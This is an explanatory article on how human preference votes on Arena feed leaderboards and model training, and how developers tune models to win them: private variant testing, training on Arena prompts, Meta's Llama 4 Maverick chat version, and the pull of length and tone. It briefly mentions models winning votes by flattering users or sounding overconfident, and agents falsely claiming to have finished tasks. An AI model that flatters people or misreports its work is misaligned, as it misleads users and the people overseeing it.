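# Tuning AI Models to Win Human Preference Ratings, and How This Distorts Their Behaviour

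## How human preference votes are collected and used in training

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Developers first train it on a huge body of existing text (pretraining), after which it can continue almost any passage but does not reliably answer questions. They then train it further to shape how it responds (post-training). OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this stage for ChatGPT. The company fine-tunes the pretrained model on examples of ideal answers, then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and each update makes highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

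Some answers are hard to score automatically. Software can check a sum or run a piece of code, but it cannot easily check whether a condolence letter has the right tone. Most people would struggle to write down a rule for such a letter, but they can read two letters and pick the better one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) says the move from written specifications to learned scoring happened because people find it easier to compare answers than to specify what makes them good. Developers therefore collect preference votes, each of which is one person's choice of the better of two answers to the same prompt. They can use these votes to rank finished models against each other and to supply the score that reinforcement learning needs.

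### One vote, from prompt to choice

Preference voting is easiest to follow on Arena, a public website where anyone can use AI models for free. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, opened it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became LMArena, and in January 2026 the company behind it shortened the name to Arena.

A visitor to Arena types in any prompt. The site picks two models and shows their answers side by side without naming the models. It reveals the names after the visitor votes for one of the answers, as Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026) explains. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a design in which an undecided visitor can keep chatting until they can pick a winner, or press "tie" or "both are bad". Visitors can also compare models whose names they can see, but those votes do not count towards the official ranking,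 according to Arena's *FAQ*.

Voters choose between two answers instead of giving each a mark out of ten because, according to Chiang and colleagues, it is difficult to hold a large crowd of strangers to one grading standard. A harsh marker might give a seven to an answer that a generous one would give a nine, but they can still agree on which of two answers is better.

LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* analysed votes from April to July 2025 and found that about 70% were the first vote in a session. The rest came from people who kept voting, one of whom reached a 118th vote. After each decisive vote, two new models continue the conversation, and both receive the winning answer as part of its history, so a model may be continuing a chat that a competitor began. Google's Gemini models won less often in these later rounds, and the drop was smaller when the previous winning answer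 had also come from a Gemini model.

### From votes to a ranking

Arena turns its votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952 that gives every competitor a single score. The gap between two scores predicts how often one competitor beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two models with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of winning. A computer finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Voters don't have to compare every pair of models. If A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, the scores also give a forecast for A against C.

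Arena displays the results on a scale like that of chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A 100-point lead means a predicted win rate of about 64%. The text leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on 18 November was based on 9,191,536 votes and covered 422 models. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,526 points. The model in fifteenth place had 1,491, which gives the leader a predicted win rate of only about 55% against it. Even Granite 4.1 8B, a small and very cheap model with 1,305 points, should win more than one in five votes against the leader.

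The gaps are even smaller at the top of the table, where headlines can call a model "number one" because of a lead that no single voter would notice. Gemini 4 Carbon led the second-placed model by 5 points, which predicts a win rate of just under 51%, and Arena regards models within 5 points of each other as statistically indistinguishable.

A single number per model also cannot represent a circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Chiang and colleagues accept this and compute their margins of error by a method that, in large samples, does not require the formula to be exactly right. Since March 2026 Arena has turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records two biases in the resulting votes. People favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if the earlier turns of the chat came from a model by the same company.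 The formula is easy to extend, and Arena added a term for each bias so that the fit attributes those wins to position or company rather than to the model's quality.

### From votes to a trained model

Training requires a score for each answer, rather than the overall score that a leaderboard gives a model. This includes the very large number of new answers that the model writes during training, which no person will read. To score them, developers train a second model, called the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a number predicting how much people will like the answer.

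The Bradley-Terry formula does the work here too, with answers in place of models. For every recorded vote, the training procedure computes a penalty, or loss:

loss = log(1 + e^−(reward of chosen answer − reward of rejected answer))

Suppose the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 and the rejected answer 1. These scores imply a 73% probability that the chosen answer would win, which gives a loss of 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the probability would fall to 27% and the loss would rise to 1.31. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the total loss over all the votes. Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, the trained model ranks the answers to a prompt by their Borda score, the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers an answer to a randomly chosen rival.

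Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, then trains the language model to score highly on the reward model. Its classical objective has two parts:

maximise: expected reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

The first part is the average reward of the answers that the new model writes. The second is the KL penalty. The KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities for possible answers have moved from those of the starting model. It is zero when the two are identical, and it grows as the new model favours answers that the old one would rarely have written. The penalty is there because a reward model is only an imitation of human judgement, and it is least trustworthy on text unlike anything the voters saw. β sets the price of moving away, so a smaller β means harder optimisation. (Halpern and colleagues write the price as 1/β, which turns large and small around.)

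A small β can turn a mild majority preference into nearly the only answer users see. In the ideal case, the objective has an exact solution in which the new model's probability for an answer is proportional to the starting model's probability multiplied by e^(reward/β). Suppose the starting model writes two answers equally often and 62% of voters prefer the first, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.5. With β at 1, the trained model writes the first answer 62% of the time, matching the voters. With β at 0.1, it writes that answer more than 99% of the time. Real training only approximates this solution, but the effect is in the same direction, and Halpern and colleagues warn that errors that look minor in the reward model can grow in this way.

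Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. It rearranges the exact solution, which gives the trained model's probabilities in terms of the rewards, to give the rewards in terms of the probabilities. The reward of an answer then equals β × log(new probability / starting probability), plus a constant that is the same for every answer to that prompt. The constant cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss, so a developer can compute the loss directly from the votes and the two sets of probabilities. Training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to its starting value and lowers that of the rejected one. In its basic form, DPO learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, whereas RLHF scores new answers as the model writes them.

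A 2024 experiment combined both uses of votes. For LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, researchers trained models by DPO using different reward models, then put the trained models on Arena, where 12,190 votes decided which training had worked best. They wanted to learn which laboratory tests of a reward model predict what people will like once training is over.

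Votes are usually only part of the reward used in training. OpenAI combines several reward signals, which measure whether answers are correct, safe, consistent with its written rules and liked by users. It says that the relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour. The votes are therefore only one possible cause when a finished model has an odd habit.

### Where the votes come from

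Much of the early preference data came from hired annotators. Chiang and colleagues compared one such dataset, released by the AI company Anthropic, with their own from Arena. Anthropic's had 338,704 conversations from 143 people, all in English, or well over two thousand per person. Arena's, as of January 2024, had 243,329 conversations from 90,051 people in 149 languages, or fewer than three per person. An employer can train its annotators and give them a rubric, but with so few annotators, each person's habits strongly affect the data. Arena's visitors ask their own questions and follow no rubric.

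People also give feedback while using AI products. OpenAI tests candidate models on a small share of ChatGPT users and looks at their side-by-side choices, thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and patterns of use. A thumbs-up rates a single answer, so it is not strictly a preference vote, but it can still be used in training. OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to an update of its GPT-4o model in April 2025.

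Arena now competes for customers with Mercor, Surge and Scale AI, which supply paid human labelling for post-training, according to Constantin (2026) in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. Arena began as a student project. By June 2026 its annualised revenue had passed $100 million, according to *$100M in eight months* by its chief executive, Angelopoulos. Angelopoulos also reported more than 10 million visitors a month, and more than 82 million votes and 700 million conversations across all of Arena's leaderboards, which also cover images, video and code. By October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*.

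LMArena earns its money from AI laboratories and other companies that pay for evaluations. In a press release, LMArena (2026) lists OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies that use its evaluations to improve their models. Developers can also test unreleased models on the site under codenames. Arena says in *How It Works* that it shares some user feedback with developers, and in its FAQ that it first removes identifying details. In 2025 LMArena told its users that their preferences had already changed how models are trained and which ones are released. The company has a commercial interest in making this claim, though its revenue suggests that its customers agree. It is harder to establish from outside how much of the shared data developers use directly in training and how much they use only to choose between versions of a model.

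### AI judges that imitate the voters

Human votes take days to build up, so Arena also uses a system called AutoEval, which produces a ranking in under an hour with a reward model trained on millions of those votes. AutoEval takes a real prompt and one model's answer from a past battle and has a new model answer the same prompt. The reward model scores both answers, and AutoEval converts the difference into a predicted vote, which it adds to the usual ranking formula.

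To test the judge, Arena trained it on data up to the end of April 2026 and applied it to models released afterwards. The rank correlation with live human results was above 0.98. When two models were more than 10 points apart, the judge picked the higher-rated one over 90% of the time. This is strong evidence that the judge reproduces human votes, but it doesn't show that the judge identifies better answers. If visitors tend to reward confident mistakes, a judge that imitates them well will do the same, faster and on prompts that no visitor has seen.

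### What a vote does not record

Arena's staff released 140,000 votes in 2025. The key fields for each vote were the two conversations, some automatic tags, and the result, which could be the first model, the second, a tie, or both bad. The data don't include voters' reasons, so if the winning answer was more accurate, longer, warmer and better laid out, we can't tell which of these qualities led to the vote. Gosai, Gu and colleagues (2026) do collect reasons in *Voice Showdown*, Scale AI's ranking of voice models. They ask people who have compared two spoken replies whether the losing model misheard them, gave a poor answer or simply sounded worse. Early in a conversation most losses came from mishearing, while after the tenth turn the content of the answer mattered more. But these explanations do not affect the score, which counts every loss the same.

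Votes also don't record how strongly people prefer an answer. If 64% of voters prefer answer A, nearly everyone may find the two answers about equal, with a few more leaning towards A. Or the 64% may like A only a little, while the other 36% find it useless or offensive. The Bradley-Terry model assigns the same gap in both cases because it estimates the gap from how many people vote each way. Even a tie is ambiguous, as Arena notes in its account of AutoEval, because it can mean two strong answers or two weak ones.

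The record also does not show whether the voter could tell a right answer from a wrong one. People often ask a question because they do not know the answer, and they do not have to look it up before voting. Chiang and colleagues found good agreement between crowd votes and those of expert raters, so the votes are far from arbitrary. Voters could still agree with experts on average while making systematic mistakes on the prompts where checking is hardest. Arena has started to measure some things by other means. Its ranking of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, opened in June 2026 and uses signals such as retries and file downloads as well as votes. In October it added an Alignment Index that tracks failures, including false claims to have finished a task.

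## How developers tune models for a preference leaderboard

A developer can raise its rank on Arena in several ways besides building a better model. It can test many unreleased variants on the site and publish only the one voters like best. It can train on the prompts and votes of Arena's visitors. It can also build a chat version for voters and release a different model to everyone else.

Much of the public evidence on these practices comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which draws on records of about two million battles and covers 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, an AI company with its own models on Arena, and the team began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared in fewer battles than its rivals. Arena published a point-by-point reply. Both sides had something to gain from their version of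 events, but they disagree about fewer of the numbers than the tone of the exchange suggests.

### Testing many variants and releasing one

Near the end of development, a company usually has several candidates for release, with the same pretrained model but different post-training. One may be better at maths and another at conversation. The company connects each candidate to Arena under a codename, and visitors vote on it in ordinary battles. Once there are enough votes, Arena privately reports the score to the company. The company can then release the top scorer and drop the rest, whose scores never appear in public.

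Arena leaves these codenamed models out of its published data, so Singh and colleagues had to look for them on the site. From January to March 2025, their program opened about 150 battles a day and asked the models who had made them. Arena discards votes from chats in which a model reveals its identity, so the program did not affect the ranking. The researchers found 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon, plus another 16 from Meta on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that read images. Fourteen models never identified their maker. These counts are estimates because models sometimes misstate who built them. The study happened to cover the weeks before Meta launched its Llama 4 models, when Meta had the most to test.

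Developers were probably testing several variants at once before the study began. In November 2024, an experimental Gemini model took first place on the 14th, a new version of ChatGPT-4o took it on the 20th, and another experimental Gemini model took it back on the 21st. Singh and colleagues think it unlikely that Google could have retaken first place a day later without this kind of testing.

They also say that only a few favoured companies knew they could do so, and they found no private models from academic laboratories. Arena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It counted nine pre-release models from Cohere in early 2025, two or three times as many as from OpenAI or xAI, though some of Cohere's were experiments for the study itself. In the same reply, Arena promised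 that a future policy would state explicitly that all developers may test multiple variants, which suggests the old policy was unclear on this.

### How much of the winning score is luck

Choosing the best of many variants raises the published score even if the variants are equally good. Suppose a company submits 27 copies of one model. Different visitors ask each copy different questions, so the 27 measured scores scatter around the true score. The standard error is the typical size of this scatter. If the scores follow a bell curve, the highest of the 27 is on average about 2.0 standard errors above the true score. With 10 copies the gap is about 1.5 standard errors, and with 50 it is about 2.2, so most of the benefit comes from the first few copies.

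In mid-October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon led Arena's text ranking with 1,525 points, plus or minus 9, from 4,892 votes, according to *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026) on the Chinese technology site IT之家. If that margin is the usual 95% interval, the standard error is about 4.6 points. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of votes, so the error would be about 6 points for a model with 3,000 votes and about 10 for one with 1,000. The best of 27 identical copies would therefore score about 12 points too high after 3,000 votes, and about 20 points too high after 1,000.

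Twelve points correspond to a predicted win rate of just under 52%, but they would have moved October's tenth-placed model up to third.

Arena ran its own simulation, starting from real votes, and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 13 points calculated above for 50 copies. Singh and colleagues report much larger gains. In the revised text of their paper, the best of 20 variants gains about 50 points, although a summary box still gives an older figure of about 100 points from 10 variants. A 50-point gain from 20 variants requires their scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points, more than four times the standard error at 3,000 votes. In its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena fairly objects that the researchers chose this spread themselves and that the size of the gain follows from that choice.

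The note also criticises the simulation for mixing luck with real differences between variants. That distinction matters more than either side's figure. Suppose the 27 variants' true scores differ by a typical 15 points because voters like some of them more. After 3,000 votes each, the top variant would appear about 32 points above the average one. About 28 of those points would be real and about 4 would be luck.

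New votes reduce only the part of a model's score that came from luck. In the example of identical copies, the 12-point error falls to 6 after another 3,000 votes and to about 1 after another 30,000, if the early votes stay in the calculation. The 28 real points remain however many people vote, because new visitors like the same things about the model that the first ones did.

Cohere tried this on the live site by submitting the same small model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlap and the difference is ordinary noise. But a developer that can publish the higher of two noisy scores still gains, in this case by about 6 points on average. Cohere also submitted two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had been serious candidates for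 release. They scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. That gap is a little over two standard errors, so at least part of it is probably real.

The score gap between real variants depends on what the developer changes. In the October 2026 standings, two public settings of Claude Opus 4.6 were 6 points apart, and two of Opus 4.7 were 7 points apart. A developer seeking a higher score would presumably try changes that voters notice more.

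Arena says that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model, and that any non-trivial boost must come from substantial improvements. In a statement quoted by the technology news site The Decoder, it called tuning models to millions of people's preferences "a positive thing". Whether this is right depends on why the winning variant won. Users benefit if it makes fewer mistakes, but a variant that wins by flattering people or sounding more certain than it should will keep its lead in new votes just as reliably.

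Testing a new version directly against the old one can also mislead a developer about how much the model has improved. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, examined 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Roughly, a 20-point gap in the ranking looks like a 27-point gap when the two versions meet. The figure was 1.26 for different sizes of the same generation and 1.12 for models from the same company. One explanation from choice theory is that two near-copies agree on almost everything, so the voter decides on the few details that differ. The effect was related to how alike the two models' answers were in wording and formatting. A company whose new version comfortably beats the old one may therefore have changed only a detail, and its lead over other companies'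 models will be smaller.

### Training on Arena's prompts and votes

A company that runs its model on its own servers automatically receives the visitor's prompt in every battle involving that model. Under the policy that Singh and colleagues examined, a developer whose model ran on someone else's servers could ask Arena for only 20% of the data about its models.

A company can use the prompts to see what visitors ask, then give those subjects more weight in training or generate similar prompts. If it also has the votes, it can use them to train a reward model or run DPO. Although visitors can ask Arena anything, past prompts are a useful guide to future ones because some recur. Singh and colleagues analysed 197,217 single-turn conversations that Cohere's models had received and found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting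 near-copies.

The interests of Arena's visitors are also a little unusual. One released set of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer. The site also limited prompts to 12,000 characters at the time, so nobody could test a model there on a long contract. A company that tunes a model for Arena's prompts is tuning it for these visitors' uses, which may differ from its customers'.

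Singh and colleagues estimated each company's share of the data from its models' share of battles. Google received 19.2% and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. The large companies had more models on the site, and Arena showed those models more often. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, compared with at most 3.3% for Reka, a small company. Private variants also bring in data. When Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

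Arena objected that open models had 40.9% of the battles, and that the 8.8% figure left out well-known ones such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. But the study's two figures for open models add up to 38.6%, so the two sides nearly agree on the total and mainly disagree about which models to call open. Arena also said it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. This is a reasonable policy for a website, but it gives the companies already ahead the most data for improving their models.

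Models stop collecting data once Arena retires them. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost disappeared from battles without an announcement, while Arena's public code listed only 47 as retired. The rate was 80% for proprietary models and 88% to 89% for open ones. Retirement can also disturb the ranking, because a retired model keeps a score earned on older prompts. In a simulation with four models, the researchers gradually changed the kind of task users asked for, and retiring one model halfway through altered the final order.

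To measure how much training on Arena data helps, the team fine-tuned a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters in three ways, using the same number of training steps each time. Samples from Arena battles made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples, and the rest came from Cohere's own collection. They compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. The last figure is 112% higher than the first, which is the relative gain of "up to 112%" in the paper's summary.

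Arena replied that the test had no human voters and so is not evidence of how models would score on Arena itself. Singh and colleagues defend it by noting that Arena-Hard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But that correlation comes from comparing ordinary models, and it might not hold for a model trained to resemble the test data, especially if the AI judge favours a certain style of answer more than people do. The size of the gain is another reason for caution. If people had voted as GPT-4o did, the extra wins would be worth about 200 Arena points, nearly the whole gap between the top model in the November 2026 text ranking and the tiny Granite 4.1 8B. A commercial chat model has already had extensive conversational training, so it would surely gain much less.

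The researchers also tested the three models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. The model trained without Arena data scored 66.5%, the one trained with 30% Arena data scored 64.4%, and the one with 70% scored 65.9%. They conclude that Arena data improve performance on prompts like Arena's without making the model better in general. This is plausible, but a short round of training on conversations mostly teaches a model how to answer, and would probably not raise its exam score whatever their source. A better test would have used everyday requests from people who had never visited Arena.

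Singh and colleagues had no access to other developers' training data, so their experiment doesn't show what those companies did. They infer that developers are probably using the data they receive from Arena, because a high rank is commercially valuable.

### Llama 4 Maverick, a chat version for voters

On 5 April 2025 Meta released two models for anyone to download, Llama 4 Scout and the more capable Llama 4 Maverick. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised Maverick's performance for its price and mentioned that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on Arena. That score put Meta in second place. The announcement described how Meta had trained Maverick, but not how the experimental version differed from it.

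People who tried the downloadable Maverick soon noticed that it behaved very differently from the one on Arena. *Llama 4*, in the AI newsletter Interconnects, explained that they were different models and that Meta had not released the one with the famous score. It called this "sneaky". Meta had disclosed the difference, but in a phrase that a casual reader could easily miss.

Arena responded within days in a statement that the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) reproduced. It published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles so that people could judge for themselves. It said Meta should have made clearer that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta had not interpreted the policy as Arena expected. It also promised to test the public version and change its rules.

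In the published battles, the experimental version of Maverick gave long, heavily formatted answers with a lot of emoji, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). When Arena corrected for length and formatting, that version dropped from second place to fifth. The public version then entered the ordinary ranking in 32nd place. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* put it below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time.

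The Decoder warned against reading too much into that rank, because many of the scores were very close and some older models ranked above popular newer ones. Still, a fall from second to 32nd is hard to explain by chance. Luck in choosing among Meta's 27 private variants can't be the main explanation either, since the two versions wrote in visibly different ways. The experimental version still ranked fifth after the correction, so voters may have liked something besides its length and formatting, such as its tone.

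Meta did not deny building a special version. Its spokesperson, Ashley Gabriel, told The Verge, in a report preserved in the AI Incident Database, that "we experiment with all types of custom variants". Gabriel described the model as a chat-optimised version that "also performs well on LMArena". The Verge judged that Meta had not explicitly broken the rules. This was generous, because LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* limited the public leaderboard to generally available models, and nobody could download the experimental version.

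Some people made a more serious accusation, that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the questions from standard tests. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, said this was "simply not true" and that users were seeing uneven quality because some services had not yet set the models up properly.

The dispute came back in January 2026, when Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, admitted to the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". The team had picked different models for different tests to get higher scores, according to his account in Slashdot's *Results Were Fudged*. He said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the whole generative AI group.

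This is strong evidence that people inside Meta saw the episode as more than a misunderstanding about policy. However, LeCun was neither neutral nor close to the work. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that he was leaving to found a company based on a rival approach to AI, and had had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama. His remarks also don't contradict Al-Dahle, because a team can enter a different model for each test without training any of them on the answers.

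### Arena's rules and developers' practice in 2026

Singh and colleagues ended their study with five proposals. Arena has fully adopted one of them in its rules, last updated on 30 April (Arena, 2026), and has left private testing largely unchanged.

| Proposal by Singh and colleagues, 2025 | Arena's rules, April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested, with no retractions | Arena shares results for unreleased models privately, and a developer may withdraw a model during the test |
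| Cap the number of private variants, for example at three at a time | All developers may test several variants, as far as the system has room; the rules set no number |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | Arena sets no quotas, and may retire a model that is unavailable, out of date, or worse and dearer than several others |
| Choose battles so as to reduce uncertainty fastest | Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, with extra battles for new and leading ones; Arena reweights the votes to correct for this |
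| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena has done more about luck. In its 2025 reply, it promised to mark a model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes, if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The 2026 rules apply to every model that went through anonymous testing, even if there was only one variant, but they require "enough" fresh votes without giving a number. The label warns readers about the part of a score that will fade, but it doesn't show how many variants scored lower than the listed one.

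The rules also deal with the Maverick case. A developer that wants a model ranked before its full release must let people chat with the model on Arena and make it generally available within two weeks. The developer must also confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the score until it can test the public version. Once the test of a public model has begun, the developer can't pause or stop it.

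A developer may choose the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) for its public model on Arena. The same model can behave quite differently with instructions to be chatty than with no instructions. A business that buys access to the model and writes its own instructions may therefore get responses in a different style from those that earned the score.

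Developers now routinely test models privately on LMArena before release. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reported more than 300 pre-release tests and just over 400 public models when the site had more than 3 million votes. Under the 2026 rules, every battle must include at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles must be between public models only, so unreleased models could appear in up to 80% of battles. Arena shares conversation data from these tests with the developers, expressly to help them improve their models.

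The outside evidence on how many variants each company tests is now old, because Singh and colleagues stopped collecting battles in March 2025. Arena's policy does not require developers to disclose the number. The easiest way to learn more would be for Arena to publish the number beside each score, since it already has the records.

The identity rule probably has the side effect of passing behaviour tuned for voters on to customers. Meta's experimental version of Maverick existed only on Arena, so people who downloaded Maverick did not get that version's behaviour. Today, a company that tunes a model for voters must release that same model to keep its rank.

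## Why length, formatting and tone win votes

People usually prefer the longer of two AI answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) uses votes from a chat service whose users are occasionally shown two models' answers and choose the better one. An answer 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) longer than its rival won 67% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. The figures don't add up to 100% because some votes were ties. Users also favoured answers that had more formatting and answers that took longer to load.

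A developer that wants votes therefore has a reason to make its model wordy, whether the extra words are useful or only look thorough.

### How style control works

In 2024 the small, cheap GPT-4o mini ranked level with much larger models on Arena, and Claude models ranked lower than many of their users expected. *Does style matter?*, by LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, tested whether style was the reason. The researchers extended the Bradley-Terry formula to include the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headings, lists and pieces of bold text.

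P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B + style term))

The style term is the sum of the four differences, each multiplied by its own coefficient. The differences are relative. For length, the formula is (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B), so 40 tokens against 20 is a big difference (0.33) and 520 against 500 is a tiny one (0.02). The fit then finds the model scores and coefficients that together make the recorded votes most probable. It can separate the effect of length from a model's strength because the same model's answers vary in length. If a model wins more often in battles where it writes more than its rival, the fit attributes those extra wins to length and not to the model.

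Length had a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. LMSYS normalised the differences first, which usually means scaling each one to a standard deviation of 1. If so, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good rival has a 56% chance of winning, an advantage of about 43 Arena points. The same difference in lists adds about 5 points. Only 28 points separated the first model from the tenth in Arena's text ranking of November 2026, so the way the site corrects for style can easily decide the order at the top.

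The coefficients for formatting are easy to misinterpret. The coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111 when the researchers left length out of the regression. Answers with lists tend to be longer, so the higher figure includes some of the effect of length.

This is how the correction changed the overall ranks of six models. Models could share a rank when their scores were too close to separate.

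| Model | No correction | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok 2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The two small models fell furthest, which suggests that style had hidden a real gap in ability. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved from second place to joint first. LMSYS also wrote that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but in its own results the model stayed sixth overall and rose only from fourth to third on hard prompts.

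Scale AI found similar shifts a year later with newer models. Correcting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth, while Claude Opus 4 rose from sixth to third. Both Gemini models tended to write long answers.

Style control has since become the normal way to read Arena's text ranking. The tracking site LLM Reference describes the style-controlled version of 28 October 2026 as the default view. LMArena found in 2025 that the coefficients had stayed fairly stable over time. Style had a different effect on votes for models that search the web, so in August 2025 Arena returned that leaderboard to the ordinary formula while it studied why.

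### Cheerful answers and emoji

In April 2025 LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added tone and emoji to the regression. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the answers into five tones from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Correcting for tone, emoji and the earlier style features together lowered Grok 3 and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick in the ranking and raised Claude 3.7.

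Tone had a much smaller effect once the regression also controlled for length. The coefficient for a very positive tone was 0.029, compared with 0.238 for length. The emoji coefficient was practically zero, at −0.004. These data give no reason to think that the emoji themselves won votes for the chatty Maverick, though voters may well have liked it.

Voters' apparent dislike of cold answers may partly be a dislike of wrong answers. In LMArena's sample of a negative answer, the model responds to a riddle about Sally, who has three brothers with two sisters each. It tells the user that part of the question was unnecessary, then says that Sally has seven sisters, when she has one. A voter who rejected this answer could have been reacting to the rudeness, the arithmetic or both. In the sample of a very negative answer, the model calls the user's question nonsense but correctly says that nobody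 has ever transported Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge.

Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% to 46%. Arena suggests that some users asked the model to insult them for fun and voted for it when it did. A single coefficient for rudeness would average these users' preferences with those of everyone who wanted a polite answer.

### Whether good formatting is part of quality

A reasonable objection to style control is that presentation matters to readers. Someone comparing three phone contracts will understand a table faster than a long paragraph, and a beginner may need every step of a calculation written out. If better models give fuller explanations because the questions need them, correcting for length underrates them. LMSYS acknowledged this problem, giving the example of a model that reasons step by step, which makes its answer both longer and more likely to be right.

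In a blog post, Liu (2026) tried to test the objection using 98,000 of the votes that LMArena released in 2025. Liu gave a statistical model 11 simple features of each pair of answers, such as word count and number of paragraphs, but no information about what the answers said. Given a random winning case and a random losing one, the model still ranked the winning case higher 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

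Liu then looked only at battles between models whose overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other. If style just showed which model was more capable, it should have predicted nothing here. The figure fell to 58.5%, but this was still higher than the 53% from knowing each model's overall win rate. The coefficient for word count fell from 0.58 to 0.14, while paragraphs and bullet points mattered more than before.

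This is decent evidence that style matters between evenly matched models, and that much of the raw advantage of length comes from stronger models writing more. Liu overstates the result by concluding that formatting "decides the winner" in close contests, since 58.5% is not much better than chance. The test also doesn't fully answer the objection, because two models with the same average can still write answers of very different quality to a particular question, and the better answer may be the longer one.

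Users preferred slower answers in Scale AI's data. Scale AI guesses that they took the wait as a sign of careful thought, but models that reason at length before answering are also slower, and they did better on difficult prompts. A regression on past votes can't show whether people liked the wait or the reasoning that caused it. An experiment could, by delaying a random half of otherwise identical answers. Researchers could test length in a similar way by showing some voters a full answer and others a version without the repetition. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of this kind.

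Whether to correct for formatting also depends on what the reader wants to know. OpenAI's o3 often returned plain text on Scale AI's site, and correcting for formatting alone raised it from ninth place to fifth. The corrected ranking is useful to a company putting o3 in its own product, where a line of instructions could fix the layout. The uncorrected ranking reflects what voters experienced, including the text being harder to read.

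Style control can remove the average advantage only of the features it measures. A developer can still gain from unmeasured features, or by adding length mainly where voters like it more than average. The correction also applies to the leaderboard, not the votes, so a reward model trained on the raw votes will reward length unless the company training it makes a similar correction.

### Careless and dishonest votes

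Some voters don't read the answers properly. Zhao, Rush and Goyal simulated the effect of this in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, using a public set of 55,000 Arena votes covering 64 models. When they replaced 10% of the votes with random ones, Llama 2 13B rose from 39th to 34th, Mistral 7B fell from 36th to 41st, and Llama 2 7B stayed 21st.

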